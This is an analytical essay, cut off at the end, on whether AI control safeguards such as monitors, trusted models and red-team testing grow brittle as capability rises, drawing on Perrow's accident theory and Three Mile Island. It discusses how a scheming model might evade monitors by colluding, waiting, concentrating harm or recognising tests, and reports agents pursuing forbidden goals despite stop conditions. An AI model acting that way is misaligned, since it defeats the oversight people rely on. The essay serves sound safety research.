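# Does control-based AI safety become more brittle as AI capability grows?

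## What the claim says, and what coupling, complexity and brittleness mean

Containment-style safety means preventing harm by restricting and watching a system, without relying on the system to have good aims. A bank does this with its staff when it splits the vault combination between two employees, which protects the money even if one of them is dishonest and the bank doesn't know which. AI control is a research agenda that applies the same idea to AI by designing safeguards that should hold even if a model is working against the company that developed it.

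AI companies already use safeguards of this type. OpenAI uses a monitor to watch the AI agents that write code inside the company. A monitor is a person, model or program that inspects a system's actions and raises alerts. Tarre (2026) reported in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* that this monitor runs on one of OpenAI's own models. After a session, it checks the agent's tool use and internal reasoning for conduct that conflicts with the user's intent or with security rules, and passes suspicious cases to people.

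The other half of containment is restriction, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists the boundaries that matter: permissions, network access, tools, how long a system may act on its own, and what people do with its output. These boundaries can be inadequate even without a technical "escape". An operator may grant broad access because it makes the system more useful, or a user may act on harmful information from a system that can only produce text. Operators have more reason to grant access to more capable models, so any link between capability and failure may be partly due to human choices.

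Some researchers argue that containment-style safety becomes more brittle as AI capability grows. Roughly, they expect it to work well up to some limit and then fail abruptly. People who agree with this claim can still disagree about what would prove it, because "capability" and "brittle" can each mean several things.

### What "capability" covers

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, defines "powerful AI" in *The Adolescence of Technology* as a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and that also works alone on tasks lasting hours, days or weeks, runs as millions of copies, and acts at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.

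Greater skill, longer tasks, more copies and higher speed each make containment harder in a different way. A more skilled model takes actions that are harder for an overseer to judge. In a long task, harm can be spread over many steps that each look innocent. More copies produce more activity for monitors to read. A faster model leaves less time between an alert and the damage, although Amodei notes that the physical world and other software may slow it down. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that emergency kill-switches and rollbacks may not be effective against agents that act at superhuman speed and scale.

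Researchers can measure some of this. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, tracks task length across more than a hundred software problems in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. Task length is the time a human expert needs, so a model with an eight-hour horizon may finish an eight-hour task in minutes.

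A safeguard can cope with growth in one of these quantities but not another. A monitor that recognises every harmful act of a very skilled model may still fail when a thousand copies of a mediocre one produce more activity than it can check.

### Coupling and interactive complexity

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed the vocabulary for this kind of problem in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*, which grew out of his study of the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He later condensed the book into an encyclopedia article, *Accidents, Normal*.

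Coupling is how quickly and directly a change in one part of a system forces changes in others. In a tightly coupled system, steps cannot be delayed, their order is fixed, only one method leads to the goal, and there is little slack. Slack is the spare time, capacity or separation that lets people act before a fault spreads. The only buffers are those the designers built in. In a loosely coupled system, people can pause, change the order or use a substitute, and they often find buffers that nobody planned. AHRQ PSNet's *Normal Accidents* (2019), a summary for health-care workers, describes a tightly coupled process as one that must finish within a certain period once it has started.

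Interactive complexity is the degree to which parts of a system can affect each other in ways that nobody planned or can see. In a complex system, parts sit close together, share connections and feed back into one another, and operators can read their state only indirectly. A chemical plant that uses waste heat from one stage to warm an earlier stage is complex because a fault in the later stage can affect the earlier one. Perrow calls the opposite kind of system linear.

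Combining the two properties gives four kinds of system. An assembly line is linear and loosely coupled, so a stoppage in the middle is easy to understand and does not interact unexpectedly with a fault near the end. A dam is linear and tightly coupled, so engineers can see what has gone wrong but cannot isolate the failing part from the rest. A university is complex and loosely coupled. People and courses affect one another in unplanned ways, but a colleague can stand in for an absent teacher and a dean can retract a bad decision. A nuclear plant is complex and tightly coupled, so small faults can combine in confusing ways and spread before the operators understand them. Perrow held that serious accidents in complex, tightly coupled systems are rare but inevitable, a conclusion that other safety researchers dispute.

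A system's position on the grid can change. According to Perrow, air traffic control became more loosely coupled once controllers could keep aircraft in narrow lanes with fixed distances between them. AI seems to be moving in the opposite direction. In *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023) classed the AI of the time, like universities, as complex but loosely coupled, because few products fed one model's output into another. They expected the coupling to tighten. One modest remedy they proposed was a confirmation screen that makes the software wait for a person before it acts.

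Three years later, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, modelled a coding agent inside a typical AI company, and their diagram shows several of Perrow's traits. The agent's code passes through review into the company's codebase, which the agent then reads as background for its next task, creating a feedback loop. One set of policies sets the agent's permissions, the review requirements and the monitor's alert thresholds, so if those policies loosen, every safeguard weakens at once. The monitor also runs after the agent has acted, and its risk score may reach reviewers after they have accepted the code. Carlucci and colleagues worked from public documents and did not observe any company's operations, so the diagram shows how such a system could be arranged but not how often it goes wrong.

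### Brittleness

*Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* (Woods, 2018) describes brittleness as a rapid fall-off or collapse of performance when events push a system past what it can handle. David Woods works in resilience engineering, the study of how systems keep functioning when something unexpected happens. His examples of brittleness in the abstract of a lecture, *The Discovery of Graceful Extensibility Reframes the Pursuit of Autonomy*, are the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003 and a collapse of the Texas energy system.

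The usual engineering opposite of brittleness is graceful degradation, in which performance worsens gradually as conditions get harder, and people notice while the system still partly works. Woods prefers to contrast brittleness with graceful extensibility, which is more demanding because somebody must have capacity in reserve and know when to use it. For example, after a mass-casualty event, emergency department staff bring in new resources and change how they work so they can carry on beyond their normal limits.

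Today's failure rate is a poor measure of brittleness, as an invented example shows. Two companies each have AI agents that submit 1,000 code changes a day, and at each company human reviewers miss 2% of the harmful ones. At the first company, reviewers split their day evenly among all the changes, so as volume grows, each change gets less attention and the share of harmful changes they miss rises in proportion. At the second, reviewers give every change full attention, in order of arrival, and can handle 1,200 a day, but each change goes live 24 hours after submission even if nobody has reviewed it.

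| Changes per day | Harmful changes that go live when reviewers divide their time | Harmful changes that go live when reviewers work through a queue |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2% | 2% |
| 1,200 | 2.4% | 2% |
| 1,300 | 2.6% | 2% for twelve days, then 100% |
| 2,000 | 4% | 2% for a day and a half, then 100% |

At 1,300 changes a day, 8% over the limit, the queue grows by 100 a day. After twelve days it holds 1,200 changes, a full day's work, and from then on every change goes live before it is reviewed, so the safeguard fails completely. Nobody could have told the two companies apart by measuring the miss rate at 1,000 changes a day, and at 1,200 the brittle arrangement looks better.

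The length of the queue would have been the warning. Woods recommends that managers measure something similar, which is how much room a system has left to respond. He calls a system saturated when current demands have used up that room. He also cautions that the saturation point moves, and that the people responsible for a system tend to be overconfident about where it lies.

The damage from the overload depends on how much slack the system has. If the second company held every change until a reviewer approved it, the same 1,300 changes would cause delays and complaints, but no unreviewed code would go live as long as managers tolerated the delays and kept the rule.

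### Three claims in one

The claim about containment and capability can mean that failure becomes more likely, more sudden, or harder to foresee. One of these can be true without the others. For example, the review queue fails suddenly, but a manager who watches the backlog has twelve days' notice.

To show that failure becomes more likely, researchers would need to find that monitors catch a smaller share of harmful acts as the capability gap between the overseen model and its less capable overseer widens. Steady or rising detection across several generations of models would be evidence against the claim. The result depends heavily on whether the safeguards improve too, since fixed safeguards become less effective as models get better at evading them. Researchers at EleutherAI, an AI research group, point out that advanced AI will be better at both evading monitors and building them, and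 they doubt that verbal argument can settle which effect is larger.

Expert evidence so far supports both sides. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues interviewed 25 experts and reviewed the literature for *Loss of Oversight*, a report for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. They identified more than twenty ways oversight could degrade and concluded that the foundations of oversight are likely to erode unless developers intervene. AISI's summary, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, adds that existing techniques largely work well on the models available at the time, and that experts disagree about whether monitoring a model's actions will be enough to prevent harm. Taylor, writing in a personal capacity, judged that overseers can usually catch AIs that deliberately do bad things. This is evidence about the level of risk in May 2026, and only indirectly about whether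 that risk is rising or falling.

Evidence that safeguards fail suddenly would be a safeguard that performs steadily over a wide range of capability or load and then gets worse within a narrow band. A gradual decline would be evidence against it. Carlucci and colleagues describe both kinds of decline. Safeguards weaken over weeks and months as exceptions to permissions accumulate and staff remove alert rules that have never caught anything. They weaken overnight when the company switches to a new model, because the monitors were calibrated for the old one.

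The model swap also shows how easily an observer could misread the evidence. Companies raise capability in jumps, one release at a time, so a safeguard that declines smoothly with capability may still appear to fail suddenly when a much more capable model is released. Only a sharp drop plotted against capability or load, rather than time, would show that the safeguard itself is brittle. Smaller steps between releases would help if the decline is steep but smooth, while guarding against a sudden drop requires knowing the level of capability or load at which it happens.

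The idea that failure becomes harder to foresee would gain support if safeguards failed while tests and routine measurements looked normal, and lose support if measurements worsened first or people had forecast the failure. UK AISI reports that frontier models increasingly recognise tests and adjust their behaviour, which makes good test results less reassuring. It adds that developers do not routinely track many of the properties on which oversight depends, so some oversight could disappear unnoticed. But a published list of more than twenty pathways is itself a form of advance warning, at least for the period before AI research becomes fully automated, which is as far as the report's ratings extend.

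Hindsight badly distorts this kind of evidence. Perrow recounts in *Accidents, Normal* that US safety inspectors declared a Union Carbide chemical plant in West Virginia very safe shortly before it released toxic gas. Afterwards they called the plant an accident waiting to happen. Only measurements and records made before a failure can show whether people could have foreseen it.

### What accidents elsewhere can and cannot show

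As Carlucci and colleagues note, no catastrophic loss of control over an AI system has happened, so nobody can calculate its frequency from experience. But nuclear power, aviation and the chemical industry have decades of experience with safeguards that rest on much the same five assumptions as AI control: that overseers can recognise harm, that safeguards do not fail together, that alerts leave time to act, that tests are at least as hard as real use, and that people act on alerts. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which draws lessons for AI from disasters in other fields, treats accidents as combinations of contributing factors rather than chains that lead back to one broken part. A combination such as an overloaded reviewer and an outdated alert threshold can recur in systems with completely different machinery.

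Accident records, however, are a biased sample. Perrow complains that investigators who find conditions A and B after an accident will blame A and B, while nobody investigates the plants that had both and ran without trouble. Failures alone cannot show that complexity or coupling makes failure more likely, so systems that grew more complex and stayed safe are equally important evidence. Perrow's article includes a case that went better than many had feared. When the year 2000 arrived, many computers mishandled the date, but the failures stayed isolated. Repairs beforehand had helped, and Perrow also concluded that the world was less tightly coupled than many had thought.

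AI control differs from these cases mainly because it assumes that a model may try to defeat its operators, which a reactor does not do. This assumption is a precaution, and people can adopt it without believing that models are hostile. Amodei, for example, rejects the idea that misaligned AI is inevitable but regards it as a real risk. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) separates accidental from adversarial incidents because an adversarial system will anticipate containment measures and prepare against them. One of the methods that Carlucci and colleagues borrowed from other industries assumes that people and machines are doing their best under imperfect conditions. The researchers acknowledge that a model adapting its behaviour to evade monitoring would violate that assumption.

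If two safeguards each miss one fault in a hundred, independently of each other, both will miss about one fault in ten thousand. That figure holds for faults that occur by chance. A model that intends harm can wait for, or look for, a situation that both safeguards miss, and the average is then a poor guide to the risk.

Failures in other fields therefore apply to AI control more readily than successes do. An opponent would hardly have strengthened safeguards that broke down with nobody working against them. Safeguards that held, as they mostly have in commercial aviation, may have done so partly because nobody was trying to defeat them.

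## What AI control assumes, and who doubts that it scales

Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt proposed AI control in 2024 in Redwood Research's *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled*. They were concerned about scheming, in which a model hides bad aims and works against its developers' efforts to find and correct them. A company can defend against this with alignment, which means making sure the model isn't scheming, and with control, which is meant to prevent a catastrophe if it is. If the company uses both, scheming leads to a catastrophe only when both fail.

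### What the agenda recommends

A company first decides which of its models it can trust. A trusted model is one the company judges too weak to do serious harm deliberately, so it can work as a monitor. An untrusted model is capable enough to do such harm, and nobody can verify its aims. The company can't trust a model just because it behaves well, since a scheming model would behave well too. In 2024 Shlegeris and Greenblatt trusted GPT-4 because they thought it was too weak to scheme.

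The untrusted models do the difficult work, while trusted models review their proposed actions and pass the most suspicious ones to people. In Filan's interview *AI Control with Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt* (2024), Greenblatt suggested that people might look at roughly one action in a thousand, because human labour is scarce. The company also limits the untrusted models' permissions. Before it relies on these safeguards, testers act as a hostile model and try to defeat them. Greenblatt wants the testers to look for the best strategy such a model could follow, as cryptographers do, rather than guess at its psychology.

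Shlegeris and Greenblatt think companies can do all this without a research breakthrough, because control depends on what a model can do, which testers can measure at least roughly. Nobody has a reliable way to measure a model's goals. Security teams already work in a similar way, attacking their own defences to find weaknesses. Shlegeris and Greenblatt guessed that control would take about 10% of a company's resources by the time AI had doubled the speed of the company's work. They thought it was probably harder than protecting a large cryptocurrency exchange from thieves.

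### Five things that have to be true

The list of five assumptions is a reconstruction from the arguments of Shlegeris and Greenblatt, who never published such a list and might divide the assumptions differently.

Visibility means that overseers can recognise a harmful act when they examine it. Greenblatt told Filan that control needs models that cannot take actions which look fine to people, even after long, detailed review, but have effects nobody would have predicted. Redwood Research expects control to fail against a model with superhuman skill at hacking, persuasion or manipulating scientific results, though superhuman skill at the board game Go would not matter. The essay adds that actions which are only "quite hard to understand" would still make the situation considerably worse, so visibility can weaken gradually.

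Independence means that safeguards do not fail together. The essay treats it as a central assumption that the trusted monitor is not secretly helping the model it watches. Its outlook would have been much more pessimistic if every model smarter than GPT-3 might be colluding. Safeguards can also fail together without collusion, for example because two models learned the same mistaken idea of what safe code looks like. Control needs protection against both kinds of failure, but the essay mainly addresses collusion.

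This assumption becomes especially hard to maintain as models grow more capable. A monitor has to be weak enough to trust but strong enough to understand the work it checks. As the capability gap between the monitor and the monitored model widens, a company must either keep a monitor that understands less and less of the work or replace it with a stronger model that it has less reason to trust. Shlegeris later wrote, in Redwood Research's *Thoughts on the conservative assumptions in AI control*, that the idea of a "trusted" model is probably not robust enough for companies to use when control becomes important.

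AI control also assumes that alerts arrive early enough for people to act. Shlegeris described to Filan an AI research assistant that stops when a monitor flags one of its commands and resumes only when a person approves the command. The pause is meant to give people time. But careful review is slow and expensive, so it can cover only some actions, and a model could concentrate its harm in a few actions or a short period. The essay therefore calls for fast automated monitors as well, so control still depends on whether those monitors can detect the harm.

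Adequate testing requires testers who are at least as good as the model at finding attacks. Shlegeris and Greenblatt think this is achievable for early systems because testers have months to work and can fail repeatedly, while a model that fails once may expose itself. Testers also assume the worst about the model, for instance that it knows exactly which safeguards are in use and that all its copies act together. Even so, if tests implied a less than 1% chance of catastrophe from scheming models, Shlegeris and Greenblatt would put the real figure at 5% to 20%.

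Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, is more doubtful still. In *Should we control AI instead of aligning it?*, Leike asks how a company could know that its testers had covered every strategy or drawn out the model's full ability. If testers find no successful attack, their report would look the same whether none exists or they were not good enough to find one. Leike still favours monitors as an extra layer, since they are cheap and have almost no downside, but objects to a company relying on them so that it can use a model it knows it has not aligned.

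The last assumption is that people will act on alerts. Proponents of the control agenda count catching a model in a harmful act as a success because they expect a company to be far more likely to shut the model down afterwards. Greenblatt told Filan that the company should stop, tell the world and think carefully before resuming, but conceded that this might be too optimistic. If the company carried on, it could at least study the attempt and how close it came to succeeding.

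Shlegeris has since become more pessimistic about companies. Shlegeris thinks that if AI surpasses human capabilities within five years, it is more likely than not that no leading company will carry out a plan clearly shown by evidence to keep catastrophic risk below 1% a year. That forecast is about plans made in advance, and a company might react more strongly to a model it had caught misbehaving. The forecast is still awkward for AI control, which depends on companies taking expensive precautions.

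### What its supporters say about scale

In Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?*, Greenblatt gives three reasons why he expects the danger to rise quickly with capability. Models that can do more reasoning out of sight are more likely to develop seriously bad aims without anyone noticing. Companies will use capable models more and give them wider permissions. A more capable model also has a better chance of succeeding if it tries to cause harm.

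Greenblatt attaches rough numbers to this. They assume that a company makes no particular effort against hidden bad aims.

| What the AI does for AI research | Risk, expressed as an equivalent chance of AI takeover |
|---|---|
| Makes it 3 times as fast | 0.25% |
| Makes it 10 times as fast | 5% |
| Automates it fully | 25% |

Between the first two rows, the speed-up roughly triples and the risk rises twentyfold. Greenblatt calls the numbers very uncertain. They also estimate the risk without countermeasures, so we can't tell from them whether safeguards get weaker. Risk could rise this steeply even if good safeguards kept preventing the same share of it.

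According to Greenblatt, safeguards might raise the level of capability that a model needs in order to escape. For example, if a model at level 50 on some capability scale could escape from a company with no safeguards, monitoring might raise the threshold to 55, and tighter permissions might raise it to 60. A model at level 58 could then no longer escape, and the company would gain however long it takes developers to get from 50 to 60. This answers the objection that anyone restraining an ever stronger opponent must eventually lose, because a delay is useful if people use the time to solve alignment.

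It is less useful if progress is fast, because developers might advance ten levels in a month. The threshold also doesn't specify how the chance of escape changes below it. That chance could rise steadily from level 50, or stay near zero until level 59 and then jump.

Redwood's founding essay on control calls it a fundamentally limited approach, because people and trusted models have limited abilities and the capability gap will eventually be too large. Redwood's writers have never claimed that companies can keep raising the threshold forever. Once the gap is too large, effective safeguards become impractical for companies, and testers can no longer tell whether safeguards work.

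It matters a good deal whether the cost becomes unbearable first or testing stops working first. If it is the cost, managers will know because they will see the bill. If it is testing, the company could keep getting good test results after its safeguards had stopped working, and the failure would be hard to foresee whether it came slowly or quickly. *AI Control*, Redwood's current summary of the agenda, expects models to keep improving at recognising tests and at strategic reasoning. It concludes that trustworthiness will be harder to verify and control more important, but the same improvements also make control harder to test.

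The agenda's claim is therefore about a range of capability. Shlegeris and Greenblatt expect AI to become very dangerous and "transformatively useful" before it becomes uncontrollable. They use "transformatively useful" to mean able to substantially reduce the risk from later AI, probably by speeding up research by a large factor. A company would use control to get work from models in that range and would delay building stronger ones.

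They feared that the range might last only six months or a year if developers went as fast as they could, but hoped to stretch it to several years. Part of their case is that a company gains less than it might expect by going further. Suppose the research that would make today's safety work obsolete would take 30 years without AI, and setting up the safeguards takes three months. An AI that makes research 30 times as fast finishes in a year, or 15 months with the setup. One that makes it 3,000 times as fast finishes in under four days, or just over three months with the setup. The second AI saves about a year but is far more dangerous. The numbers are illustrative, and a company that feared a rival might still think a year worth the risk.

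### Wentworth's objection: the wrong models and the wrong failures

*The Case Against AI Control Research* (Wentworth, 2025) objects that control is meant for early systems, while Wentworth expects catastrophe to come mostly from later and much stronger AI. Supporters of control hope that early systems will do the research that makes those later ones safe. Wentworth thinks this research will probably fail because of its poor quality rather than sabotage by a model.

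Wentworth calls such work "slop". It looks fine at first glance, but researchers can't safely check it, because the real test would be to build the dangerous system. So the company believes it has solved the problem and goes ahead. If several generations of AI lie between the early systems and the dangerous ones, each generation has to get the next to do good safety research, and the same error can occur at any step. Wentworth thinks a sensible estimate of the chance that early AI schemes successfully is between 2% and 20%, but that most of the total risk lies elsewhere.

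Shlegeris replied that this was a reasonable account of control's limitations but a poor reason to give control less than about 20% of safety research. Shlegeris thought that stopping early models from escaping or sabotaging research was clearly useful, whatever comes later. Shlegeris also counted getting good research out of scheming models as part of control, although researchers had mostly studied how to prevent catastrophes. Getting good research out of models that are not scheming is a separate problem, which Shlegeris also wanted people to work on.

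Eight months later, Wentworth wrote that he and Shlegeris had identified their disagreement but had not debated it. Wentworth expects scheming by early AI to be either unlikely or relatively easy to fix, and Shlegeris expects the opposite.

Reporting from 2026 supports part of Wentworth's case. For Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, a journalist asked alignment researchers how they would decide that a model was ready to do safety research independently. They knew of no public benchmark for this and no agreement on what would be good enough. Seth Herd, a researcher at the Astera Institute, said that models are better at saying things that sound right than things that are right. So companies may well struggle to tell good safety research from bad. The interviews do not show whether this is a bigger danger than scheming.

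Wentworth's objection is about how much control is worth, and it would stand even if control never failed suddenly. A company could stop every escape and every act of sabotage, then approve a flawed plan for its next model. But the objection does weaken the visibility assumption for safety research, because reviewers who cannot spot an honest mistake in that research would have at least as much trouble spotting a deliberate one.

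### Kulveit's objection: fewer warnings

Kulveit (2025), in *AI Control May Increase Existential Risk*, worries that control would prevent incidents whose damage would push governments and companies to act. A weak rogue AI that its developer failed to stop would do some damage, but societies would usually defeat it because they already have many ways of resisting a takeover by any single agent. If control stops the same AI inside the company, Kulveit expects a vague announcement that the safety systems performed as designed, after which little changes.

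Kulveit compares control to a dam that holds back yearly, five-year and ten-year floods but is too small for a fifty-year flood. People feel safe and build houses near the water, so when the large flood comes, it does more damage than it would have without the dam.

That dam is brittle, and its earlier success makes the eventual failure worse because it encourages people to build close to the river. A town that kept its houses back from the river would get the benefit of the dam without the added loss.

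A defender of control replied in the comments that the most worrying acts, such as quiet sabotage of a company's research, would never become public accidents. If the company did not catch them, nobody would, so monitoring should produce more evidence of danger overall. The defender also thought that an AI was unlikely to escape and do obvious harm until it had a plausible chance of taking over, so control would suppress few useful warnings. Another commenter thought it wrong to let a disaster happen to people so that they would learn from it. Kulveit answered that the post did not advocate creating warnings deliberately.

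Kulveit was not persuaded on the main point and expected incidents to range fairly smoothly from small to very large. Kulveit argued that damage matters, partly because aviation safety problems were often known but states acted together only after people had died. Kulveit also doubted that a company would shut down a model it had caught sabotaging its work, which directly challenges the response assumption.

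If a company keeps a caught sabotage attempt private, control has removed a warning whenever the attempt would otherwise have become public. If the company has to publish the attempt and the evidence, people get the warning without the damage, though a near miss may move them less than a disaster would. Kulveit's argument is therefore a good reason to require disclosure but a weaker reason to do without control, since the defender is surely right that some sabotage would go unnoticed without it.

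### A position paper that calls safeguards brittle

In *Position: AI Safety Requires Effective Controllability*, Li, Feng and Sun (2026) say that runtime safeguards, which operate while an AI system is working, are often brittle over long interactions. They wrote 900 high-risk tasks for AI agents, each with an explicit restriction or stop condition, and gave them to an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The agent continued towards the forbidden goal in 63% of the tasks. Two kinds of publicly available add-on safeguard reduced this to 58% and 59%. On tasks that involved gathering information about internal systems, the agent failed 93% of the time without the add-ons and at least 90% of the time with them. Agents often acknowledged a restriction and then pursued the same goal by other steps.

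The add-ons did little from the start, so these results, though bad, are not evidence of brittleness. The main experiments used only one model, so they cannot show a trend with capability. The researchers also built the tasks with prompting methods designed to overcome safety training, so 63% is not a failure rate for ordinary use. The add-ons were a weak version of control because they were extra skills for the agent, and the agent often treated restrictions as preferences. Redwood's agenda relies instead on separate monitors and on permissions that the model cannot waive.

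Li and colleagues themselves conclude that companies need more control. They want limits that last through a whole task and that the surrounding software enforces whether or not the model cooperates. They argue that better alignment would not make this unnecessary, because a model can be well behaved in general and still fail to yield to a stop signal. They accept that a badly designed control layer could itself make a useful system brittle. Shlegeris and Greenblatt had already warned in 2024 that a scheming model could trivially defeat many naive safeguards, so neither group would be surprised that simple ones perform poorly.

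### An agreed ceiling and a disputed cliff

Both supporters and critics of control agree that it works only up to some level of AI capability. Redwood Research expects that control can't keep wildly superintelligent AI safe without alignment or something like it. Wentworth's objection starts from the same limit, and Leike finds it unclear how well control would scale to superhuman models. Supporters and critics differ somewhat about where the limit is. Shlegeris told Wentworth that control would probably still reduce the risk from "moderately superintelligent" models, though he admitted that the phrase was vague.

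There is no agreement on whether control fails suddenly near the ceiling. It may decline gradually instead, because work can become harder to review little by little and a company can respond by reviewing more of it or restricting the model further. Safety then holds up for a while as costs rise, as long as managers keep paying.

This picture would not hold if one dangerous skill improved suddenly. Greenblatt told Filan in April 2024 that this was among the top five concerns about the whole approach. Models had improved sharply at particular tasks, but Greenblatt had seen few cases where a useful skill far exceeded a model's other abilities. Shlegeris added that only a small number of superhuman skills would defeat control and that each would require an extreme jump. Both were judging from the models of that time.

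Very rapid progress in all capabilities is a different worry. In a LessWrong forum discussion, *Does the AI control agenda broadly rely on no FOOM being possible?*, one participant feared that AI might improve itself quickly through better software alone. Another answered that the leading developer could still spend some of its computing power on safety research. Fast progress would move models through the controllable range quickly, but a failure within weeks would not show that the safeguards themselves were brittle.

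A scheming model could also make a smooth decline look sudden by waiting. If it holds back until it expects to succeed, people outside the company will see few failures and then a large one, even though its chance of success was rising all along. The defender of control who answered Kulveit reasoned this way and so predicted a more abrupt pattern of public failures than Kulveit did. A growing record of small and medium-sized incidents would favour Kulveit's view. A long quiet period would be harder to interpret, because people would see the same thing whether the models were safe or waiting.

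## Three Mile Island, 1979: operators who could not see the fault

On 28 March 1979, trained operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania watched a reactor lose cooling water for more than two hours without realising what was happening. They lacked the visibility that AI control takes for granted. Nobody was trying to deceive them, and some of the instruments that misled them were working as designed.

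The reactor was a common type that heats water under enough pressure to keep it liquid. This water flows through steam generators, where it boils a separate supply, called feedwater, to drive a turbine. A tank called the pressuriser keeps the pressure steady with a cushion of steam above the water. If the pressure rises too far, a relief valve on top of the tank opens.

### Two hours and twenty-two minutes

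Shortly after 4 a.m., the feedwater pumps stopped. With no feedwater to carry heat away, the reactor's own water grew hotter and expanded, and the relief valve opened, as it should have. Eight seconds after the first pump stopped, control rods dropped into the core and ended the nuclear reaction. The fuel still gave off about 6% as much heat as before, so it needed cooling.

The pressure soon fell far enough for the relief valve to close, but it stuck open. A lamp on the control panel went out because the valve was no longer receiving the power that opened it, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had shut. Perrow explains in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* that the plant had installed the lamp after the same valve failed once before. The plant chose a cheap version that showed the command sent to the valve rather than the valve's position.

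A second fault added to the operators' confusion, though it made no significant difference to the outcome. Emergency feedwater pumps had started, but closed valves blocked both of their pipes for eight minutes. Two lights on the panel showed that the valves were closed. A maintenance tag covered one light, and nobody knows why the operator missed the other. About 100 alarms went off within minutes. Craig Faust, one of the two control room operators, later told the presidential commission that he would have liked to throw the alarm panel away, because it gave him no useful information.

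The most damaging decision came less than five minutes into the accident. As the pressure dropped, two emergency pumps automatically began pushing about 1,000 gallons of water a minute into the reactor. Edward Frederick, the other operator, shut one down and cut the flow from the second to less than 100 gallons a minute.

Frederick had a good reason. No gauge measured the water in the core directly, so the operators judged it from the level in the pressuriser, which was high and rising. They had been trained never to let that tank fill completely, because without its steam cushion the pressure would be hard to control and the plant might be damaged. Normally, a full pressuriser also meant a full reactor. But with the relief valve open, the pressure had fallen so low that water in the reactor was turning to steam and pushing the remaining water up into the pressuriser, so the gauge correctly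 showed a high level in the tank while the core was running out of water.

Other signs of the leak had innocent explanations. According to one emergency procedure, a temperature of 200°F in the pipe below the relief valve meant the valve was open, but the valve had been leaking slightly for weeks, so the pipe was usually about that hot. The operators remembered readings of around 230°F, while the plant's records show 285°F. The computer printout that could have corrected their mistake was at one point an hour and a half behind. Soon after 5 a.m., the main coolant pumps began to shake because they were pumping steam as well as water. The operators turned them off to protect them, which ended the forced flow of water through the core.

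At 6:22 someone closed a backup valve and stopped the leak, two hours and twenty-two minutes after it began. Witnesses disagreed about whose idea it was. *Accidents, Normal* credits a person who had just arrived, but Frederick testified at one point that the crew could think of nothing else to try. More than a third of the reactor's water had escaped through the relief valve and another drain in the first 100 minutes. After the leak stopped, the operators did not restore the emergency water supply for almost an hour, and more than half the core melted.

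### The warnings that went nowhere

Eighteen months earlier, the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there had also cut back the emergency water. They found the fault before it damaged the core, partly because the reactor was running at only about 9% of capacity. An engineer from Babcock & Wilcox, which had built both reactors, investigated and proposed warning every plant that used the equipment.

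According to Perrow, that proposal passed between departments for months and reached a manager in customer services, who eventually told a colleague at the water cooler something like "it's okay, no problem". The colleague did not know which problem he meant. Babcock & Wilcox sent the warning out only after the accident at Three Mile Island, nineteen months after the engineer wrote it. An engineer at another utility had separately described almost the whole sequence in a report. The nuclear regulator received that report in 1977 and did not share it.

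Perrow thought everyone involved had done roughly what their job required. Plants sent the regulator about 2,000 reports of significant events a year, and nobody had a workable way to analyse them. The important warning stood out only once people knew which accident to look for. Even then the correct advice was uncertain. When operators at another plant followed the new instructions a few months later, the instructions proved dangerous, and experts changed them back to something closer to the old ones.

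Two engineers at different organisations foresaw the most important mistake. This evidence, which comes from Perrow himself, suggests he went too far in concluding that an accident of this kind cannot be foreseen. The industry's difficulty was finding the engineers' reports among thousands of others, and people can work on that problem.

### Why Perrow thought such accidents inevitable

Perrow begins by observing that every part of a system can fail, including its design, its procedures and the people who run it. *Accidents, Normal* lists four failures at Three Mile Island. Three had happened before, and the operators could easily have dealt with any of them alone, but the four interacted in ways nobody had foreseen.

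Designers cannot check every combination of faults because there are too many. An operator testified that the plant had one or two thousand valves and that one or two might at times be in the wrong position for no good reason. With 1,000 valves, there are 1,000 ways for one to be wrong, about 500,000 ways for two and about 166 million ways for three. Training therefore covered accidents with a single main cause, and operators who faced an unfamiliar accident tried to fit it to a case they knew.

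Tight coupling then takes away the time operators need to work out what is happening. In Babcock & Wilcox's design, the steam generators could boil dry within two or three minutes of losing feedwater, compared with 15 or 30 minutes in other manufacturers' designs. The design had a commercial advantage because the reactor could keep running when the turbine stopped. Manufacturers therefore made the same physical process more or less tightly coupled depending on what they wanted from it.

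If unforeseen combinations keep arising and some of them spread faster than people can respond, a serious accident will happen eventually, but Perrow's theory does not give the rate. He expected the American industry to accumulate 400 reactor-years in the five years after he wrote. Over that period, the chance of at least one such accident is 33% if the yearly chance per reactor is 1 in 1,000, and 0.4% if it is 1 in 100,000. An accident is inevitable at either rate given unlimited time, but a government might reasonably accept the second risk and refuse the first.

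Perrow also argued that safety equipment adds complexity. One of the four failures at Three Mile Island was in a newly installed safety device. The plant had a backup system for cooling the reactor, but a supervisor avoided using it because it might leak, and instead released radioactive gas. An official at Babcock & Wilcox was reluctant to recommend a direct gauge for the water level in the core because the gauge would make other problems worse.

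Finally, Perrow argued that a tightly coupled system needs central control, because a fault spreads too quickly for discussion and only people at the top can see the whole system. But a complex system needs local freedom, because only the operators closest to a strange fault are likely to understand it. Perrow doubted that any organisation could provide both. He saw no clear solution except expensive redesign, and thought that society should abandon some technologies, including large nuclear plants.

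A company that runs a thousand copies of an AI agent would face a similar conflict. An engineer who knows one part of the software is best placed to notice an odd change to it. Stopping all the copies at once requires a central switch, and the people who control it may not understand what the engineer has seen. Researchers who study high-reliability organisations, which do dangerous work with very few accidents, dispute that central and local control are incompatible.

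### Testing the theory on refineries

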